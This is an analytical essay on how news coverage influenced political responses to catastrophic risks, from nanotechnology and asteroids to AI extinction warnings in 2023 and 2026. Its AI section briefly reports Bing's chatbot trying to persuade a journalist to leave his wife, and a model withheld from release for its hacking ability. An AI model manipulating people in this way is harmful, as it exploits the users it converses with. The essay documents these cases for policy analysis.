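In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if one machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. With unlimited material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler used the term "gray goo" for a version of this disaster in which tough replicators consume the living world.

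Politicians liked nanotechnology and mostly ignored the risk of grey goo. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, at a hearing about how new technologies could help the environment. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology research programme. Officials used the word "nanotechnology" mainly to mean new materials and very small devices, and Drexler's assemblers had little part in the programme.

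Three months later, Wired published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist and a founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could cause enormous destruction with any of the three. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research. The warning was sober, Joy was a highly respected insider, and major newspapers reported it.

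The response to Joy's essay suggests that status conferral alone is not enough to move politicians. Federal spending on nanotechnology roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004. The House science committee did hold a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society in April 2003, and one witness came from the institute that Drexler had co-founded. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law that December, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It also ordered a study of responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

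The bill therefore provided billions of dollars for the technology but only a study of the extinction risk. The headlines can't have prompted the bill, because senators had introduced an early version in September 2002, two months before the release of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about swarms of deadly nanomachines. The headlines may have helped to get the study included, although Drexler's supporters were also talking to Congress directly.

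The British press took up the subject in April 2003, when the Mail on Sunday reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Other newspapers enjoyed the phrase, and many of their stories were as much about the prince's eccentricity as about the danger. Charles wrote in a newspaper article the following year that he had never used the expression and that fears of planet-eating robots belonged in science fiction. He was more concerned about ordinary harms to health and the environment, but journalists had linked his worry to a far more outlandish danger.

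That June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. The request followed the headlines, but they may not have prompted it. A Canadian campaign group had already called for a moratorium in January, and ministers who had just been through the GM dispute had good reason to ask experts early.

In their July 2004 report, the two academies found no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about tiny particles, which might enter the body in ways that larger pieces of the same substance do not, and they recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals. By then Drexler was arguing, in a 2004 article with Chris Phoenix, that factories could make things at the molecular scale without any machine that could copy itself in the wild, so nobody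 had a practical reason to build one.

Press coverage of grey goo may thus have helped to start an official inquiry, which then dismissed that risk. The press could bring the subject to ministers' attention, but experts decided which danger deserved a policy.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Astronomers who worried about asteroids used the term "giggle factor" for the laughter they met from colleagues, officials and reporters. The danger sounded like a bad film, nobody in recorded history had seen an asteroid destroy a city, and the proposed remedies included nuclear weapons in space. Even the name of the search programme they wanted, Spaceguard, came from a science-fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

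Congress acted on the risk of asteroid impacts while people were still laughing at it. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. An association of aerospace engineers urged the government to look into the danger. In 1990 the House science committee told NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects. The committee accepted that a large impact was very unlikely but thought the possible damage justified preparing for it.

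Two groups reported in 1992, one on detection and one on deflection. The detection group, led by the NASA astronomer David Morrison, proposed six new telescopes costing about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund them. The deflection group included nuclear weapons designers, and sceptics joked that they were looking for work now that the Cold War was over. Newsweek put the subject on its cover that November under the words "Doomsday Science", after an astronomer calculated that a comet had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2126.

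In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over the course of a week. Telescopes showed dark scars, some larger than the Earth, and television broadcast the pictures around the world. Before the last fragments hit, the House science committee asked NASA to plan a search that would find, within ten years, nearly all the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. Several astronomers later said that the impacts had ended the "giggle factor", the ridicule that had met warnings about such objects hitting the Earth.

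The collision is a textbook common cause of both press coverage and political concern. The politicians could see the same pictures as the journalists, and the committee reacted within days, too soon for a gradual change in the tone of coverage to have persuaded it. The media still mattered because television carried the pictures. But the committee had asked for studies four years earlier, so the comet strengthened an interest that some members already had.

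Funding took longer to arrive. NASA formally adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of the kilometre-wide asteroids in 1998, and its spending on the search rose to a few million dollars a year. By then there had been another scare, in March, over an asteroid that for one day seemed to have a chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. Two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer, and the House held a hearing in May, before the second film was released. The Air Force also had telescopes that could do much of the work cheaply. Any of these could have helped increase the funding, including the films, though they were sensational.

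A law can be more symbolic than it looks. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide within 15 years. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin, partly because Congress didn't provide enough money.

The British politician most associated with the risk of asteroid impacts was Lembit Öpik, a Liberal Democrat MP whose grandfather had been an astronomer. Newspapers joked about his campaign, but he continued it. Because he was a backbencher in a small party, the publicity may have helped him more than the jokes hurt him. In January 2000 the government set up a task force on the risk.

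Asteroid researchers could also estimate how often impacts happen by counting craters and asteroids, an advantage that people who warn about AI lack. In a 1994 article in Nature, Clark Chapman and Morrison put an American's chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, roughly the same as in a plane crash. Reporters could cite this calculated figure, and politicians could use it to defend the cost. The remedy was also uncontroversial because it began with searching for asteroids.

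### The four cases side by side

| Danger | How the press treated it | What came first | Words | Deeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Respectfully, with some monsters | Scientists' warning, 1974 | Hearings and at least twelve failed bills, 1975–79 | NIH rules, 1975–76; Cambridge rules, 1976–77 |
| GM food in Britain | With alarm; several newspapers campaigned | BSE and soya imports, 1996; Pusztai's claim, 1998 | Calls for a moratorium; ministers' attacks on the press, 1999 | Tighter regulation; delay to commercial planting, 1999 |
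| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Soberly at times, then as a joke | Drexler's book, 1986; Joy's essay, 2000 | Hearing and official studies, 2003–04 | None aimed at self-replication; large research budgets |
| Asteroid impacts | As a joke, then more seriously | Near miss, 1989; comet on Jupiter, 1994 | Requests for studies, 1990 and 1994 | NASA search goal, 1998; law, 2005 |

GM food and the Cambridge hearings support the claim that news coverage can move politicians. In both cases, politicians learned from critical coverage about something in their own area that they had the power to stop. Nanotechnology counts against the version of the claim that stresses respectability, since Joy's warning was highly respectable and changed almost nothing. Asteroids count against the idea that politicians don't act on a risk until people stop laughing at it, although the laughter may have helped delay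 funding. The NIH rules of 1975 don't clearly support either side, because officials and journalists were responding to the same scientists.

Comparing a risk to science fiction does not always make it seem ridiculous. Writers and politicians compared gene splicing and GM food to Frankenstein, which made the dangers more frightening, but with grey goo and asteroids, the fiction made people laugh. One possible reason is that laboratories and food were already part of people's lives, so people could picture where the danger would come from. If so, a film reference in a story about AI could make the risk seem either more frightening or laughable, depending on whether readers have seen AI do something alarming.

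Each successful action also followed a proposal for a definite step that an existing body could take, such as stricter laboratories, a delay to planting or a search with telescopes. Joy asked humanity to give up whole fields of research, which no existing body could arrange. This pattern fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation that coverage works better when it points to a solution. But it is easy to find a pattern in four cases after the outcome is known, and the twelve failed bills are an exception because they also contained definite steps.

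The cases are a poor sample in other ways. They are all famous, so dangers that the press ignored and politicians forgot are missing. They also influenced one another. British ministers approached nanotechnology with GM food in mind, and Prince Charles was a prominent critic in both debates. Much of the history comes from participants with a view to defend, including Fredrickson, who wanted scientists to keep control of their research, and the astronomers, who thought their warnings should have been taken seriously sooner. Only the GM case has a systematic count of the coverage. For the others, "respectful" and "mocking" are judgements based on a few well-known articles.

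Four cases can still rule out strong claims, such as that politicians always wait for the press or that sober coverage is always enough, but they can't show how much difference coverage usually makes. To find that out, researchers would need to start with warnings instead of outcomes. They could list every danger that a national academy or a group of prominent scientists raised between 1970 and 2000, then record the tone of the coverage and the date of any official response. Most of those warnings probably led to neither headlines nor laws. Researchers would learn most from the exceptions, where governments acted without headlines or did nothing in spite of them.

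## AI in 2023, from laughter in the White House press room to a summit

News coverage is only one possible reason politicians took AI more seriously in 2023, though that year seems at first to be the best example of the press's influence. On 30 March, a question about AI killing everyone drew laughter at the White House. Seven months later, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit Britain had called. In between, extinction was in the headlines, but ChatGPT also spread around the world, and the heads of the leading AI companies talked privately with the American and British governments.

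### What politicians had already heard

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 news articles from the six months on either side of the launch. Media attention to AI was already at a historical high before the launch, and it rose tenfold afterward. So the surge in coverage began with the launch of a product, months before the extinction statement.

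British politicians had come across the idea of dangerous AI years earlier and had mostly set it aside. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy). In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". No policy followed immediately. On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government said in a white paper that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

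Some sober coverage of extinction risk was already in print in the United States. *The Overton Window widens* quotes a New York Times column by Ezra Klein about a 2022 survey of AI experts. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that human failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A commenter under the post knew of no American policymaker who had discussed existential risk, though some were worried about AI in general. Senator Chris Murphy had tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry and that "We aren't ready." Many people told him that this was wrong or overblown. He replied that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech" and repeated his concern, so ridicule did not stop at least this one senator from raising the issue.

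### The laughter of 30 March

The Future of Life Institute made headlines on 29 March with an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The same day, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in Berkeley. Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the problem, and he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

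Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both at the next day's briefing. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for 30 March, Doocy began with the letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre answered soberly, pointing to principles the White House had published the previous October, before ChatGPT existed, and saying that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

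Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without a halt "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who complimented Doocy on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She again mentioned the comprehensive process, said "We are taking this very seriously", and thanked him for the drama. A moment later another reporter asked to follow up on "a little more serious topic", the arrest in Russia of the Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich.

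People who work on AI risk remember this as the moment when a government laughed at them, but the journalists laughed too, and one of them had set up the joke. Jean-Pierre had answered a question about the letter seriously a minute earlier, so she was not treating every warning about AI as absurd. She laughed at a prediction that everyone would die, made by someone with no official standing and put to her as a punchline. The prediction had appeared in TIME the day before, which probably prompted the question but didn't make the prediction respectable in that room.

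Reports of the exchange were mixed in tone. Asher (2023) opened the Independent's story, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, with a line about "robots and the looming end of organised human life", then explained the letter's argument without jokes. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky and explained that he wanted to go further than a six-month pause, which viewers would not have learned from the briefing.

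President Biden was probably already interested in AI by then. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, had taken a laptop into the Oval Office and shown him ChatGPT. Levy's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* dates this to March. According to Quartz, Biden's first question was about a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey, because he had just given a medal to Bruce Springsteen, who is from New Jersey. The ceremony was on 21 March, so the demonstration probably came before the laughter. Biden then asked how people would use the technology and what the risks were. TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) suggests that the executive order Biden signed in October 2023 might not have happened without her.

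### From Hogarth's essay to Downing Street

The warnings that followed in April and May came from people reporters and ministers found harder to dismiss. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who had signed the pause letter, published a long essay in the Financial Times on 13 April about the race to build "God-like" AI. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers.

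During a Commons debate on data protection, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. This would be expected if news coverage made politicians more concerned about AI risk, although Collins could have read the letter without seeing any news about it. Lord Clement-Jones, who had led the Lords committee on AI, criticised the white paper as "toothless exhortation", but he had followed the subject for years and probably didn't need news coverage to become concerned.

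On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden dropped in. Hinton's departure had been news for only three days, so it is unlikely to have prompted the meeting. Jean-Pierre told reporters that the president "has been extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works", according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*.

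On 24 May, Sunak and his officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the cabinet room, according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025). Ritchie and colleagues write that the three executives discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. According to Downing Street's account, reproduced in the online post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, the risks discussed ranged from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

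The British government put those words in an official document after a private conversation with executives, six days before the extinction statement made headlines. Two months of news about the pause letter and Hinton may have made the phrase easier to publish, but the heads of the companies were the ones who raised the subject in that conversation.

### The statement of 30 May

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May, with more than 350 signatures. All three of Sunak's visitors had signed it, as had Hinton. Good Morning America's *AI experts warn technology poses ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) told viewers that the signatories had "sounded the alarm over the serious potential dangers". The newsletter theSkimm made the statement its top story in *RAIsing the Alarm* (2023). It joked "AI feel like I've seen this before" but still treated the warning as news, reporting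 who had signed and what they wanted.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for 31 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, whether the council took the warning of human extinction seriously. Kirby mentioned the meeting with company heads, talked about "promise" and "peril", and finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." Unlike in March, the transcript has no laughter at that point.

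The two answers are closer than they look, so they don't clearly show that two months of serious coverage had changed the White House's attitude. Jean-Pierre had also said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and Kirby never used the word "extinction" himself. The mood of the room did change, and several things could explain it: the reporter asked Kirby a plain question, Kirby is a retired admiral who had spent most of that session on the war in Ukraine, and the warning now came from people whom the vice president had hosted four weeks earlier. The last explanation fits power indexing best. The coverage did at least prompt the question, since the reporter would otherwise have had no reason to ask it that day.

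### Britain changes course

On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The company leaders had proposed a summit to him two weeks earlier, and the Lords committee had suggested an international meeting on AI ethics in 2018, so the timing alone doesn't show that he was reacting to the news. Newspapers in many countries reported the statement, but only Britain responded with a summit, which points to factors particular to Britain. Sunak had close ties to Silicon Valley and wanted a global role for the country after Brexit, and DeepMind was in London.

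The government also redirected money it had already promised. In April it had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to secure British access to the technology and encourage its use. In June it put Hogarth in charge and turned the taskforce towards safety. This was an easy decision, like those Eisensee and Strömberg studied in disaster relief, because the budget existed and a few people could make the change. His newspaper essay may have helped him get the post by showing ministers his views on AI. But he was also a well-known investor in AI companies, so they might have considered him anyway.

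*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) is the main academic study of this change. Cheung used a form of policy analysis that emphasises ideas, examining how policymakers define a problem and how that definition makes some responses seem necessary and others irrelevant. Cheung concluded that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, which people framed as a threat to humanity and so to the public interest. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung wrote that the threat of extinction "made for attention-grabbing headlines", and warned that a government can justify many things in the name of a public it has not defined.

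Cheung's result supports part of the belief, because it suggests that the framing mattered as well as the technology. The white paper in March and the summit announcement in June concerned much the same models, but officials described the danger differently. This method can't show how much the press contributed to the sense of crisis, though. Cheung traces the worry to the release of the new AI models, and *Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2025) also begins its account of the controversies with ChatGPT's launch. Ministers could have adopted the framing from Altman as easily as from the press.

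Ritchie and colleagues seem to contradict Cheung by describing Britain as keeping its hands-off approach to regulation throughout. They mostly disagree about what counts as a change. The government created an institution, spent money on testing and led a diplomatic effort, but put no new legal duties on the companies. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak questioned whether any government could write sensible laws for a technology it was still struggling to understand.

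### Brussels repeats the sentence

On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. AlgorithmWatch, a critic of such talk, notes that this was new. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 Commission document had both listed AI risks without including the collapse of society.

The borrowed wording proves that the statement reached her, but not that it did so through news coverage, since a speechwriter could have copied the sentence from the Center for AI Safety's website. Still, without the headlines in May, the sentence would have been much less familiar to the audience and so less useful in a speech.

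### An executive order and a film

On 30 October, Biden signed his executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government and gave federal agencies many tasks in areas such as fraud, privacy, civil rights and jobs.

Biden's aides gave many reasons for his interest in AI, and newspaper warnings about extinction were not prominent among them. In the Associated Press story *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed said the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard software imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive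 order* that former president Barack Obama helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

One weekend at Camp David, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, told Boak and O'Brien that if Biden hadn't already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

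The Tom Cruise film is thin evidence that a thriller can alarm a president, which would make sober journalism seem less necessary and resemblance to science fiction seem less of a handicap. Reed said that the film added to a worry Biden already had. It reached cinemas in July, after the ChatGPT demonstration and the May meeting, so it can't have started the White House's work on AI. The story also made good publicity on the day of the signing, and an aide has more reason to tell reporters about a film than about a lobbyist. Aides may equally have left out the influence of news coverage, since no White House likes to say that it was following the headlines.

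The best sign that journalism played a part in Washington comes from a profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. That spring, people were talking about how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to persuade a New York Times writer to leave his wife. Reed began to think that Americans weren't worried enough, and invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, to the White House with two colleagues. Harris had co-written an opinion piece about AI in the New York Times in March. Officials and newspaper readers were therefore hearing from the same campaigner at about the same time, and not everything he told Reed in person can be credited to the newspaper.

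### What the summit agreed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its declaration had 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union. Governments and companies agreed to work together to test new models, and an international panel was to report regularly on the science. The summit did not aim to set binding rules, as Quartz reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

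Observers disagreed about how much of this concerned extinction. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the summit moved long-term risks to the forefront. *On the UK Summit*, by a writer worried about those risks, complained that the declaration neglected existential risk and that Sunak's language had become milder. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* described a programme with plenty of room for other subjects. Countries that disagree about a danger can still attend a meeting about it, and a text that 29 parties must sign tends to lose its most alarming words. In a London speech, Harris called for action on "the full spectrum" of risks.

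The summit probably didn't win Sunak many votes. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, called it a success that voters were unlikely to notice. Sunak may still have expected voters to reward him, so presumed influence can't be ruled out, but a wish for international standing seems a better explanation for why he held the summit.

The table lists the main political moves of 2023 and what came shortly before each. The last column is a judgement based on the order of events and what participants said, so it could be wrong where they left something out.

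| Date | Political move | What came before | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | White House meets company heads | ChatGPT; the March demonstration; Hinton's departure | ChatGPT |
| 24 May | Downing Street refers to "existential threats" | Sunak's talk with three chief executives | Private meeting |
| 31 May | Kirby takes the extinction warning "extremely seriously" | The statement and its coverage the day before | Coverage |
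| June | Britain announces the summit and appoints Hogarth | The chief executives' proposal; the statement; Hogarth's essay | Private meeting, with help from coverage |
| 13 September | Von der Leyen quotes the statement | The statement | The statement itself |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order | The demonstration; months of briefings; the film | ChatGPT and private briefings |

Coverage has its clearest effect on an answer at a press briefing, which is a symbolic act. Its effect is harder to find in the decisions that cost money or imposed duties. This matches the older studies that Walgrave and Van Aelst reviewed. The pattern is also partly an artefact of the sources, because a spokesman answers reporters in public, while ministers decide budgets in private and rarely say what they had been reading.

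### What lasted

Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that interest will fade after a surge like this one but that some of the new institutions will survive, which is roughly what happened over the next two years.

Politicians kept talking about AI doom for a while. In May 2024 four senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for AI policy after nine forums with more than 150 experts. Its introduction lists the risks that brought them together, ending with "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". A year after the laughter in the White House press room, senators from both parties were willing to put that in an official document. But their largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. They also asked for money for the US AI Safety Institute but named no sum.

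Britain turned its taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, and the United States announced its own immediately afterwards. Ritchie and colleagues report that the British institute impressed people in the industry, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong". Both institutes outlived the governments that founded them, but both were renamed in 2025. Britain's became the AI *Security* Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Their powers are limited. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) urged governments to give such institutes a formal role in handling crises instead of leaving them to advise and monitor.

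The executive order was the largest American response and the easiest to undo. Three months after the signing, agencies reported that they had finished the first round of tasks, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had passed no law to replace it. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* later described the people who wrote the order as waiting for another chance to write national policy.

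In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By July 2025 it had not passed any. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, mainly from the United States. The summits continued, but the third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told attendees that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

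### The fear of crying wolf

In mid-2023 some people who worked on AI risk worried that their success that year had come too early. They thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would look foolish by about 2028, because nobody would have died, and would be harder to persuade as the real danger approached. Others answered that AI would become more impressive every year, so few people would look back on the alarm as silly.

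So far the second group has been closer to the truth. Officials did turn away from the subject in early 2025, as the warning predicted, but they cited growth and competition with China. Vance complained that safety rules would hold America back. He did not need to argue that the 2023 predictions had failed, which would have been difficult with AI improving so quickly.

The turn away didn't last either. In 2026 the Trump administration considered an order that would require government testing and approval before companies release new models, according to the advocacy group Encode. An official compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, had alarmed the White House, so a new capability did more to revive official interest than any memory of the extinction statement. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence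 and power-seeking* (2026) observed that worry about existential risk was playing an increasing role in policy debates. It objected that the arguments for the risk were too weak to justify so much political attention, whereas the pessimists of 2023 had expected indifference.

Sunak, who had taken the greatest political risk on AI, lost office in July 2024 after a campaign in which the subject hardly featured. The following year he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. Companies don't usually offer such jobs to politicians who have embarrassed themselves over a technology, though critics may object to the appointments for other reasons.

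## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the response in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could soon kill everyone. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. This appears to be much stronger evidence that publicity influences politicians than anything from 2023, but how much the warning changed depends on what members were already saying.

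### What members had said before

For *What Washington Says About AGI*, the blogger zroe1 (2026) made a rough survey of Congress in January. The blogger used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Few of the others took AGI seriously in public. Those who did came from both parties, and only the members with the strongest views on existential risk divided along party lines.

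The blogger warned that the results were noisy and that AI had written much of the code. Failing to find a statement also doesn't prove that a member had said nothing or wasn't worried. A later survey, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, found a striking partisan split. The two surveys used different methods, so they can't show whether the parties moved apart in between.

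Some members had spoken about the danger well before either survey. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing on China in June 2025 at which the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe". According to the article, the lawmakers showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

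On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) begins with ordinary worries, such as federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

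Nobody in that account laughed at Crane. Many of the lawmakers were worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general use because of its hacking ability. So a Republican could bring up human destruction at a congressional event five months before Coxon's post, more because of a new AI capability than because of a change in newspaper coverage. But this was one roundtable, on a day when most of Congress was busy with surveillance powers and the war with Iran.

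### From a post to the cover of TIME

Coxon posted on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

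Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him on X. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported early the next morning that Hubinger had also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for the problem. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years. The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation within hours of the post, according to the newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

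On Wednesday the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna called on X for a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish. By early afternoon in Washington, the left-leaning site Common Dreams had published *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), a story on the warnings that focused on Congress and put lawmakers' inaction in the headline. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day to urge them to pass safety legislation.

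On Thursday the news site Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On Friday, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that President Trump said he had no concerns about AI wiping out humanity. Axios published a detailed report on the mood in Congress the same day.

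On Sunday 13 September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said on ABC's *This Week* that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). TIME published its cover story on Tuesday, a week after the post. By then Perrigo was asking whether companies and governments could agree to act, rather than whether the warnings deserved attention. By 18 September, WNYC's radio programme *On the Media* was examining the debate itself in an episode called *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*.

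Most of the statements from Congress came before the TIME cover, so the cover can't have prompted them. TIME had already treated the subject soberly in 2023, when it put "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

### Alarm among members, little urgency among leaders

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), an Axios report of 11 September, found that dozens of members had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Their ideas varied widely, and Solender described Congress as at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

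Congressional leaders showed little sign of hurrying. The House had only four more days in session before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no hint of a wider effort. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress and that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Greg Landsman of Ohio called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with reducing the national debt.

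One senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who came with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can still lose respect in Congress by talking about extinction. The comment was about those who bring the warning to Congress, so it is weaker evidence of what happens to a politician who repeats it.

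The lawmaker expressed doubt about extinction only on condition of anonymity. In 2023, people expected politicians to hide their fear of it. The request for anonymity may mean that doubt had become the embarrassing opinion, at least for a Democrat that week. It may also mean very little, because members of Congress often ask for anonymity when they disagree with colleagues.

The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject and could "do that work for me". Since members could support the committee for reasons like this, a count of its supporters would not show how many were worried about extinction.

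### Did lawmakers react to X or to the press?

Most of the early reactions suggest that the warning spread through X. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all posted there, as did Luna, Moran, Sanders and Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote that Washington needed to "wake up". None of them needed a reporter to find the warning, and they responded to the warning itself rather than to a newspaper's investigation or discovery.

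The order of events doesn't show which source prompted the reactions. Luna posted at about 7 a.m. Washington time on Wednesday, according to the time encoded in the post's X identification number. The Wall Street Journal had already published its article, so even this early reaction could have come from either source. A member who reads about the warning in a newspaper may also respond on X, because that is where members make statements.

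The influence of journalists is easier to see in the statements that followed. Cruz spoke about legislation on "catastrophic risks" on the television programme *The View*. Jeffries made his call for urgency in a television interview, two days after Axios reported that leaders were showing little of it. Morelle, Landsman and Johnny Olszewski of Maryland gave their views to an Axios reporter. Some of these politicians commented only because a journalist wanted a statement. Jeffries may have been responding to his own members as much as to the coverage, since they had been pressing for action all week.

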